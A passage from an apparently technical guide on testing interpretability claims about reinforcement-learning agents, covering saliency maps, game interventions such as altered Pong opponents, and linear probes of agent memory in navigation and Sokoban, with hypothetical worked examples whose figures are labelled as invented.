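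Nine of the 46 claims concern agents with built-in attention, five from Mott and colleagues and four from Nikulin and colleagues. They include the claims about trip-wires and about scanning paths in Ms. Pacman. The survey counts eight of the nine as explanations and none as tested. Its list doesn't include the fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest, so the count doesn't cover everything in their paper.

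A prediction should also give a direction and a size, such as "the paddle will shift the same way as the ball, by at least half as far". That could easily turn out false, whereas almost any movement of the paddle would satisfy "the agent will respond to the ball". Before running the test, the inspector should write down the prediction and the result that would count against the claim.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

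Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change by what each change alters. The game state is the set of variables the program uses to draw each picture.

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Meaning relevant to the claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
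| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes unintentionally | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency maps are made by blurring parts of the image or covering them with grey patches. This can produce images that the game would never draw and that the network was not trained to handle. If the paddle jerks when a grey square covers the ball, the cause may be either the missing ball or the unfamiliar square.

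A semantics-preserving change tests whether a behavior stays the same. If the inspector mirrors the bricks, the paddle, the ball and its direction, an agent that aims at tunnels should aim at the mirrored tunnel.

A fat-hand change alters more than the inspector intended. Suppose the inspector moves the ball across the screen to test whether the agent uses the ball's position. The ball may now bounce off a wall on its way down and arrive later, and the agent may be responding to the delay. A test of use should deliberately change the meaning of one thing and hold the rest fixed, so whether a change is fat-handed depends on the claim being tested. Moving the player alters its distance from every enemy, which would spoil a test about one enemy but might suit a test about the player's own position.

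The pasted fish fits none of these categories, because it changed what the picture meant without changing the game state.

Atrey and colleagues changed the game state using ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games with adjustable settings. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead alters the original games by overwriting the console's memory during play. An overwrite can fail without warning. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle position appears in two memory cells, 21 and 50, but overwriting cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the new value at the next step without using it. An inspector who picked that cell would see no change in play and might conclude that the agent ignores the opponent. The inspector should therefore first check that the object moved on the screen.

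### A tunnel, a score display and an enemy

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents trained with A2C. They used gradient maps, perturbation maps and object saliency, which measures how much the output changes when each object is hidden in turn.

For the Breakout claim, they shifted the bricks and the tunnel sideways. Saliency at the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right in that frame, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original saliency pattern still did not reappear. Reflecting the scene didn't preserve the pattern either. The tunnel's presence therefore wasn't enough to explain the saliency, which also depended on where the tunnel was on the screen.

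This contradicts the part of the claim about saliency. But Atrey and colleagues did not measure where the ball went, so the agent may still aim at tunnels. It could aim equally well on both sides of the screen but use different parts of its network for each side, which would produce different saliency maps.

In Amidar, the player has to cover a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have memorised a route and used the score to tell how far along it was. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in four ways:

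- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps;
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 at similar intervals;
- fixing it at one value for the whole game;
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down.

They averaged 50 runs over the first 1,000 steps of the game. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same course as in unaltered games. For object saliency, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the strongest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

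The paper's main text describes these correlations as insignificant for all but one of the changes. The p-values in its appendix show the opposite, with only the fixed score above 0.05. But these p-values seem to treat 1,000 consecutive steps as independent, which they are not, so the size of the correlations is more informative.

The Amidar map correctly showed that the score matters to the agent, but not how the agent used it. The map looked much the same whether the agent was playing normally or badly. The drop in reward fits a memorised route, but unfamiliar displays may also have disrupted the network, since a game that starts with 3,000 points on the screen is unlike anything in training.

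The third claim was that enemies close to the player are more salient because the agent has learned to identify and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues compared distance with saliency over 1,000 frames of one episode, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or farther away. The table gives the correlations for perturbation saliency. A negative value means closer enemies were more salient.

| Enemy | Ordinary play | After moving the enemy |
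|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

In ordinary play, closer enemies were somewhat more salient in all five cases, and this is very unlikely to be chance, although Atrey and colleagues describe these results as showing no substantial correlation. The relationship mostly disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves. With object saliency, all the correlations after the intervention were between −0.063 and 0.039. The original relationship was therefore probably caused by something that usually accompanies closeness, such as the part of the board where enemies tend to approach.

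The samples of moved enemies were smaller for enemies 2 to 5, so the experiment could have missed a weak effect for them. It also doesn't show whether the agent dodges nearby enemies, because it measured saliency and not movement.

None of these agents had memory or attention weights, so the results don't show that attention weights would fail the same tests. The procedure can also test attention weights, with the weight on an object replacing its saliency. Atrey and colleagues warn that the procedure would work poorly for repeated interventions on a recurrent agent, which can remember earlier ones. An inspector can avoid this by restoring the same saved game and hidden state before each trial.

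### The opponent's paddle in Pong

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) describes Pong agents that located the ball by looking at the opponent's paddle. This paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay, and their heights had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore return most balls by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's.

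This shortcut was not visible in the attention maps. For both PPO and DQN agents, importance maps highlighted the ball and the two paddles, which is what a person would expect a good player to watch. The shortcut was not visible in the agents' scores either, because it works as long as the opponent behaves as it did in training.

The shortcut was discovered in a different kind of agent, one designed to be readable. Its program lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations between them, such as vertical distance, and passes these to a decision tree that picks the action. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable signal, because the ball flickers.

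The tree explains only its own agent, so Delfosse and colleagues tested whether agents that learn from images had the same weakness. They used two altered games. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. In the other, it stops moving after it returns the ball. When the opponent was invisible, both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a frame in which a PPO agent moves down and misses the ball, although the ball is visible.

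*HackAtari* gives scores for the opponent that stops. A game of Pong ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. The score for random play in ordinary Pong comes from the decision-tree study.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after returning |
|---|---|---|
| PPO trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| PPO trained on the altered game | not reported | 18.1 |
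| People | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.1 |

The agent trained on the altered game shows that the altered game is playable. People did no worse in it either, though there were few of them and they lost heavily both times. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, use this effect size, in which "lead" means the agent's score minus the score of random play in the same game:

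performance change = (lead in altered game − lead in original game) / |lead in original game|

For the PPO agent, the relative change is (7.5 − 36.7) / 36.7, or −0.80. The agent lost four fifths of its lead over random play but kept some ability to return the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the readable agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects. The agent then scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, so it did not need the shortcut to score well. It could also play against an invisible opponent. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), saliency maps of a skilled Pong agent highlighted the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. A new agent learned to play about as well without seeing either.

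Watching more ordinary games would not have distinguished the ball's role from the opponent's. Dillies and colleagues used a program to search about 8,000 steps of play for the equations behind Pong. The search produced the rule that the opponent moves at the ball's vertical speed, because the two speeds match in most frames. The researchers propose changing the ball's speed to test whether the opponent's movement depends on it.

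### Other reasons for a lower score

*Does DQN really learn?* (2022) offers another explanation for why Pong agents fail against an altered opponent. DQN agents learn a "kill shot", aimed high or low, that the built-in opponent can't return. If a different opponent returns it, the score may fall even though the agent never looked at the opponent's paddle.

The two altered games of Delfosse and colleagues complement each other. In one, the opponent is invisible but plays exactly as before, so a kill shot should still beat it. This rules out a change in the opponent's skill as the cause of failure, but the picture is unfamiliar because it has only one paddle. In the other, the opponent stops after returning the ball. Every frame still has two ordinary paddles, but the opponent starts its next move from an unusual place. The shortcut explains why agents failed in both games. An inspector could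 get cleaner evidence by recording whether the agent reaches each incoming ball, because that doesn't depend on whether the opponent returns the next shot.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports earlier evidence from agents trained on a custom version of Pong against an opponent that always followed the ball. When the opponent followed the ball only part of the time, the agents did no better than random play. The paper suggests that they had used the opponent's paddle as an additional clue to the ball's position.

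A low score after an intervention is sometimes not evidence about attention. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys or by climbing to a captive joey. When *HackAtari* removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, the PPO agent's score fell from 1,838 points to 0, while people's scores rose. But an agent trained without these dangers also scored 0 and never learned to climb, so the first agent may have failed because it lacked that skill, not because of what it was looking at. Without the second agent for comparison, the Kangaroo result would have looked like the Pong result.

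Blüml and colleagues extended these tests to more games and algorithms. They argue that if a change makes a game no harder for people, an agent that fails in the changed game must have relied on a shortcut. In an online study with more than 120 people, the participants' scores rose in 13 of 15 altered games, including Pong with the opponent that stops. This rules out the explanation that the altered games are harder for everyone, but an agent could still fail because it lacks a skill, as in Kangaroo, or because its network reacts badly to unfamiliar pictures.

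Their Pong results also differ between algorithms. Five of the six agents scored between 5 and 20 in the ordinary game and between −18 and −13 against the opponent that stops. IMPALA, a method designed for training on many machines at once, only dropped from 9 to 6, with overlapping 95% intervals of 7 to 11 and 1 to 10. It played less well in the ordinary game but seems to depend much less on the opponent's paddle.

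The value an inspector chooses for an intervention can also matter. When Blüml and colleagues turned all of Breakout's bricks red, their DQN agent scored 144, compared with 123 before, a difference well within the uncertainty. The DQN agents in *Attention Trajectories* had failed a similar test. The two sets of agents may have learned differently, or the colours may have differed in brightness, which is what these agents see. Testing several colours would help distinguish these explanations.

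### A worked test

A hypothetical agent moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to catch a ball that rolls down a table. The map of its one attention head is brightest on the ball, with an average weight of 0.62. The claim is that the ball's salience shows that the agent has learned where the ball is, and that this knowledge causes the paddle to move to meet it.

Before testing the claim, the inspector looks for anything else that could guide the paddle. The game draws a small shadow just below the ball, and in every training frame the shadow's position indicates the ball's. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) suggests how reliable such a cue may need to be for a model to learn it. It trained language models to use tools and found that they learned to search in response to a misleading cue when the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training examples, but mostly not when it matched in 70%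 or fewer. That threshold may not hold elsewhere, but the shadow always matches the ball, so it is an obvious candidate. The attention map can't rule it out, because a bright cell over the ball may also contain information from nearby pixels.

The game stores the ball's position and the angle of the light separately, so the inspector can move either the ball or the shadow without moving the other. As in the Pong test, where two balls are too far apart for the agent to hit both, different explanations then predict different movements.

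For each trial, the inspector restores a saved game, moves something 12 pixels left or right at random, and lets the game run until the ball lands. A second run from the same point, with the same random numbers, has no change. The measure is

follow = (paddle's shift in the direction of the change) / 12

The paddle's shift is the difference between its final positions in the two runs. A follow of 1 means the paddle moved as far as the object did, and 0 means it didn't respond.

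The inspector writes down how the result will be judged. If the agent uses the ball's position as claimed, moving only the ball should give a follow of at least 0.5. The claim passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 0.5 and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. The attention map's bright spot should also move with the ball. As a control, the inspector will move a dot painted on the table, which is the same size as the shadow and never affects play.

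In 20 practice trials, the paddle's shift has a standard deviation of about 6 pixels. To estimate the average shift to within 1 pixel, the inspector needs about (1.96 × 6 / 1)² = 138 trials. The inspector runs 200 of each kind and takes each starting point from a different new episode, because frames from the same episode are too alike to count as separate evidence. The inspector also excludes starting points where the ball would hit a side wall, since a bounce could turn a rightward shift into a leftward one.

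| What moves | Average paddle shift (pixels) | Follow (95% interval) | Balls caught out of 200 | Attention weight on ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 194 | 0.62 |
| Ball and shadow | 11.4 | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.99) | 192 | 0.62 |
| Ball only | 2.4 | 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) | 78 | 0.61 |
| Shadow only | 9.0 | 0.75 (0.69 to 0.81) | 86 | 0.60 |
| Painted dot | 0.1 | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | 193 | 0.62 |

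For the ball alone, the standard deviation in the full test is 6.0 pixels, so the standard error is 6.0 / √200 = 0.42 pixels. The interval is 2.4 ± 0.83 pixels, or 0.13 to 0.27 when divided by 12.

The claim fails because that whole interval is below 0.5. The interval also excludes zero, so the agent uses the ball to some extent, but it mainly follows the shadow. If the inspector had moved the ball and shadow together, as they always move in ordinary play, a follow of 0.95 would have seemed to confirm the claim.

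A check on attention alone would also have passed, because when only the ball moved, the bright spot moved with it and the weight stayed at 0.61. But the paddle missed most of the time.

The unfamiliar gap between ball and shadow might have confused the agent. Confusion could explain the missed balls, but it wouldn't explain why the paddle moved 9 pixels on average in the same direction as the shadow. The inspector also trains a second agent with the light at random angles. This agent catches 190 of 200 balls when only the ball moves, so the altered game is playable.

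The inspector can now claim instead that the agent guides its paddle mainly by the shadow. Repeating the test with shifts of 6 and 18 pixels would check whether the paddle moves in proportion to the shift. The ball and shadow were visible in every trial, so the result is about what the agent uses, not what it tracks. The 200 trials also describe only this agent. Agents trained from other seeds might follow the ball, much as IMPALA did not share the other agents' weakness in Pong.

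## Finding what the agent remembers but is not looking at

An inspector needs moments when an object is out of view to test whether an agent tracks it. Attention maps and camera traces can't settle the question then, so the inspector has to look for evidence in the agent's memory.

### Why looking and remembering come apart

An agent has little reason to look again at an unchanging object it remembers. Suppose a delivery robot enters a building, sees that the left-hand door is locked, and plans a route around it. If the robot looks at the door for 5 frames and then relies on memory for the rest of a 600-frame episode, the door gets less than 1% of its gaze. An inspector who ranked objects by total gaze over the episode would put the door near the bottom, even though it determined the route.

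Looking at something also doesn't guarantee that the agent remembers it. A policy without memory loses each frame when the next one arrives, however long its camera rests on an object. Even an agent with memory can do worse after looking more. In an example from Hassler and colleagues, their network had to name a digit in a cluttered image. After one glimpse it gave the correct answer, 9, a probability of 73%. Its next three fixations all landed on the same spot, and it switched to 8, with the probability of 9 between 4% and 15%.

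### Inferring covert attention from play

Psychologists call attention overt when an observer can see it, as when a player's eyes turn toward a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man. An eye tracker records overt attention but not covert attention, in which a person concentrates on something without looking at it, such as a ghost at the edge of vision or one they remember.

Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Revealing Covert Attention by Analyzing Human and Reinforcement Learning Agent Gameplay*, tried to infer the covert kind from what people do in a game. They used recordings of four people playing Atari games and trained a network to predict the players' next action from four game frames. A second network produces a map Ψ over a 26 × 20 grid, with values between 0 and 1, which controls what the predictor receives:

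input = Ψ × (current features) + √((1 − Ψ)(1 − Ψ′)) × (features from a random other moment)

Here Ψ′ is the map for the other moment. Where Ψ is 1, the predictor gets the true features of the current frames, and where Ψ is 0, it gets features that have nothing to do with the current action. A penalty on large maps pushes the network to keep only the cells that the prediction needs. With a strong penalty, the network predicted people's actions only 0.1 to 2.2 percentage points less accurately than with the whole image, depending on the game.

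The maps for people mostly covered the player's character and a few nearby opponents, while maps made the same way for trained agents covered more objects, including distant ones. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the human maps covered the cars while the chicken stood still, then the road ahead once it started walking. One Ms. Pac-Man map included a nearby ghost that the player had not clearly looked at. Krauss and Yairi suggest that the player saw it in peripheral vision.

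To validate the maps, they compared them with eye-tracking data from the same games, combining about three seconds of recent gaze positions and giving the latest ones more weight. Their score is

alignment = share of gaze inside the map / share of the grid inside the map

A map that covers 5% of the grid and contains 22% of the gaze scores 4.4, and a random map scores about 1. Across five games, the human maps averaged 4.40 and the agents' maps averaged 3.55. An expanded version of the paper, with six games, reports a statistically significant difference in the same direction.

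This comparison can't validate the covert part. Gaze is overt attention, so the ghost that the player didn't look at lowers the score, and a map that matched gaze perfectly would add nothing to the gaze data. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that no true label for covert attention is available. The score also favours small maps. A map containing the same 5% of the grid plus another 5% with 13% of the gaze would score only 3.5, although it would cover more of what the person looked at.

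The expanded version adds a test that doesn't depend on gaze. Krauss and Yairi trained new agents that received only the features selected by the human maps, about 16% of the total. These agents scored 10% higher than ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.238). Agents with masks made from gaze scored 48% lower than ordinary ones, and agents with inverted human maps scored 32% lower. So the maps pick out features useful for playing. But a feature can help predict a person's actions without the person attending to it. In Pong, the height of the opponent's paddle would help predict a player's moves even if the player never noticed the paddle, because the paddle follows the ball.

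The method also can't detect attention to anything the player remembers from more than a few frames ago, because the network never receives those frames. An inspector can do better with an artificial agent, because its memory is available as a list of numbers.

### Building a probe

A probe reads one variable out of those numbers. To build one, the inspector should:

1. run the agent and save its hidden state h at every step, together with the true value of the variable, which the simulator knows;
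2. set aside whole episodes for testing, because neighbouring frames from one episode are nearly copies of each other;
3. train a small reader on the rest;
4. measure its accuracy on the test episodes;
5. repeat the training and testing with the hidden states of an untrained agent, and again with the current frame alone;
6. edit the hidden state and check whether the agent's behaviour follows.

The usual reader is linear. For each possible value k of the variable, it computes a score wₖ · h, where wₖ is a list of weights, and it picks the value with the highest score. The reader should be small because a large one might itself compute the variable from raw information in the memory.

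The untrained agent should receive the same observations in the same order as the trained one. Even a recurrent network with random weights mixes past inputs into its hidden state, so a probe can often read recent events from that state. Only probe accuracy above the untrained agent's is evidence that training taught the agent to keep the variable. The current-frame control shows how much of the accuracy requires memory.

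### A cart 0, 5 and 20 steps after the last look

A hypothetical warehouse robot earns a reward of 1 for driving to a cart when a bell rings. The cart stands in one of four loading bays, and at each step it has a 3% chance of moving to one of the other three. The robot looks at the cart, then turns to face a wall, where it can't see any of the bays. The inspector wants to know how long it remembers the cart.

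Even a perfect memory of the last look would not always give the right bay. The probability that the cart is in the bay where the robot last saw it, n steps later, is

P(n) = ¼ + ¾(1 − 4p/3)ⁿ

where p is the chance of a move at each step. With p = 0.03, this is 86% after 5 steps and 58% after 20. The table compares it with the accuracy of several probes, in percent, using invented results. The inspector trained a separate probe for each delay.

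| Steps since last look | Present bay, from memory | Limit for present bay, P(n) | Last-seen bay, from memory | Present bay, untrained agent | Present bay, current frame only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 100 | 98 | 71 | 99 |
| 5 | 84 | 86 | 97 | 39 | 31 |
| 20 | 41 | 58 | 61 | 26 | 29 |

At step 0, the cart is still in view and the frame alone gives 99% accuracy, so the probe's 98% is not evidence of memory. After 5 steps, the frame gives little more than the 25% expected by chance, while the probe still reaches 84%. Nearly all of the drop from 98% to 84% comes from the cart moving while out of view, rather than from the robot forgetting. The probe can still recover where the robot last saw the cart with 97% accuracy.

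After 20 steps the robot does seem to have forgotten something, since readability of the last-seen bay has fallen to 61%. The memory might instead have changed into a form that a linear probe can't read, so the inspector should also try a slightly larger probe. A real loss isn't necessarily a fault, because if the bell always rang within 10 steps during training, remembering for 20 never helped the robot.

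These accuracies don't show that the robot uses what it remembers, since it might drive past all four bays in order whenever the bell rings. To test this, the inspector takes runs in which the robot last saw the cart in bay 2, waits 5 steps, adds a multiple of w₄ − w₂ to the hidden state and rings the bell. Suppose the robot then drives straight to bay 4 in 164 of 200 runs, compared with 9 of 200 after the inspector adds a random vector of the same length. That would be good evidence that the robot is tracking the cart at this delay. If it still drove to bay 2, the edit might be too weak, the robot might store a second copy of the position elsewhere, or the information might be readable but unused.

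### Maps in the memory of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without vision in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. The agents moved through simulated copies of real buildings and received only the goal's coordinates, their own position and heading, and their previous action. They earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for reaching it, with a small penalty for each step. In buildings they had not trained in, they reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, mostly by following walls. Their path efficiency, which compares the shortest route with the route taken and counts failures as zero, was 62.9%.

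The agents have no collision sensor, but a linear probe on their memory was 98% accurate at detecting whether the last action had caused a collision. It was still 96% accurate when it used only 10 of the 3,072 numbers in memory. Wijmans and colleagues compare this with 50% for random guessing. Always answering "no collision" would beat 50% if most steps were free of collisions, so the accuracy of that strategy would be a better baseline.

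A larger, nonlinear reader produced floor plans of the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The researchers scored each plan by dividing the area where it agreed with the true plan by the area covered by either plan. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained network given the same path. When an agent had followed one wall of a corridor, the reader often drew the opposite wall too. Some of that information must come from the reader, which had learned what buildings look like during its own training. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory is necessary but not sufficient for these plans.

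They also measured how well the memory preserved the agent's past positions. The average error for its position 100 steps earlier was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for readers given a memory from a different episode. This control doesn't rule out help from the agent's current input, which always includes its position relative to its starting point. The agent was probably closer to that point 100 steps earlier. A reader given only the current input would show how much of the accuracy depends on memory.

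The agent remembered some parts of its path better than others. In 216 episodes, the researchers marked detours, averaging about 100 steps, where the agent had gone roughly in a loop. Readers recovered positions on those detours less accurately than positions elsewhere. The agent kept relatively little about these detours, presumably because a dead end it has already left no longer matters to its route.

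In one of two further experiments on whether the memory is useful, the researchers rebuilt it at each step from only the agent's most recent observations. With a single observation, the agent almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which the agent travels 89 metres on average. The agent therefore uses information from many steps earlier, though this doesn't establish that it uses that information as a map.

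In the other experiment, a second agent of the same design started each episode with the first agent's final memory and travelled from the same start to the same goal. Its path efficiency was 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's. But second agents that started with an empty memory, or with one from an untrained network, scored only about 13 points lower than it did, so 13 points is a better estimate of the memory's contribution than 22. The second agent also cut corners through space that the first agent had never visited, and on routes of up to about 5 metres it often succeeded without position or heading input.

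The transplant shows that the memory contains information another agent can learn to use. But the second agent was trained to use that information, so the result doesn't show that the first agent uses it. A direct test would be to write a wall that isn't there into the first agent's memory and check whether the agent takes a detour.

It's less clear whether agents with vision remember maps. With a depth camera, floor plans decoded from the trained agent's memory were slightly worse than those from an untrained network's by the overlap measure, but better by another (61.8% compared with 53.1%). An agent that can look again may need to remember less. An agent trained in only one building may not need to remember the layout at all. Blind agents trained this way took almost perfect routes in that building but failed completely in new ones, so the layout was presumably stored in the network's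 parameters, where a probe of episode memory could miss it.

### A plan that is not on the board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read an agent's memory and then edited it. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent receives the whole board at every step, but the routes it will take are not on the board, so no attention map could highlight them.

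The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from one square's numbers whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction it would do so next. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) on unseen levels for a probe of the middle layer and for a probe given only what is on the square.

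| Next push off this square | Probe of memory | Probe of the board |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Up | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.93 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The agent never pushes a box off most squares, so a probe that almost always answers "never" would have high overall accuracy. Scoring each class separately avoids this problem. When the probes could read a 3 × 3 patch instead of one square, those reading the board improved to between 0.40 and 0.42 on the four directions, while those reading the agent's memory scored about 0.93 on each.

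The board contains enough information to work out a route, and a large network could probably do it. A linear probe can't, so the comparison shows that the agent has already done most of the computation. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the plan they read from its memory became more accurate over those steps, even though the picture on the screen did not change.

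For the edits, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To redirect the agent, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rates of these edits with those of edits that used random vectors of similar length, in percent over 200 levels of each kind.

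| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Random vectors | Route of a box | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random vectors often worked too, probably because disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success rates had standard deviations of up to 38 points, so the comparison needs several random vectors. The probe's vectors still did much better, except for box routes in the first layer, where the gap was only about 25 points. Together with the probe results, this is strong evidence that the agent's plan guides its moves. Very weak or very strong edits worked less often, and Bush and colleagues suggest that the strong ones push the memory outside its normal range, so an inspector should try several strengths before concluding that a variable has no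 effect.

The researchers also changed the board during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the plan in memory changed to go around it. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the plan changed in some levels but not in others. The researchers suspect that the agent treats some routes as finished and stops searching. These individual examples don't establish how often this happens, but they show that a stored plan can be out of date even when the agent can see the current board.

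### Whether the agent looks again as its memory fades

Combining probes with a record of gaze lets us test why an agent looks back at something. Suppose the warehouse robot is allowed to glance at the cart after the bell rings, with a penalty of 0.2. If a glance always reveals the right bay, it is worth taking when the robot's chance of being right without it is below 80%. P(n) falls below 80% after 8 steps if the cart moves with a probability of 3% per step, and after 4 steps if that probability is 6%.

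If the robot has trained with both carts and can tell them apart by colour, it should glance back sooner for the faster cart. A robot that always glances back after a fixed delay would wait equally long for both. These figures assume the robot remembers its last look perfectly, so a robot that forgets should glance back earlier.

Delay and uncertainty usually rise together, so a correlation between stale memories and glances doesn't show that uncertainty causes the glances. The inspector should compare runs with the same cart and the same delay, such as 6 steps, and check whether the robot glances more often when the probe assigns similar probabilities to several bays. Editing the hidden state gives stronger evidence. The inspector can replace the part that the probe reads with its average over many runs, which removes the record of any particular bay. If the robot looks back because its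 memory is unclear, it should then glance more often, and a random edit of the same size should have less effect.

Recent studies cover parts of this test. Kerr and colleagues moved a target while EyeRobot was placing an eraser, and the robot's eye followed the target to the new location independently of the arm. The robot succeeded in all of these trials, compared with 40% for a robot with a wrist camera and a fixed camera. This shows that gaze can respond to a change, but the researchers did not measure whether the robot remembered the old location. In LEAP, by Gökbakan and colleagues, an inspector could read the agent's maps without a probe and check whether the camera turns toward places where the maps are incomplete.

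*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) tests the effect of fading memory on two simulated agents that read bar charts, one with a fast strategy and one with a slow one. To simulate the fading, the researchers made the agents' beliefs spread out a little at each step. With a little decay, both agents took more steps before answering and became more accurate. The fast agent benefited more because it had tended to answer too early. Beyond a decay rate of 0.2, the slow agent's accuracy fell sharply because it forgot too much before it finished.

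These agents use active inference, a method in which an agent chooses actions partly to reduce its own uncertainty, so their extra steps follow from a rule the designers chose. To find out whether an agent trained only on task reward learns to look back without such a rule, researchers could impose the same memory decay on it and count how often it looks back.
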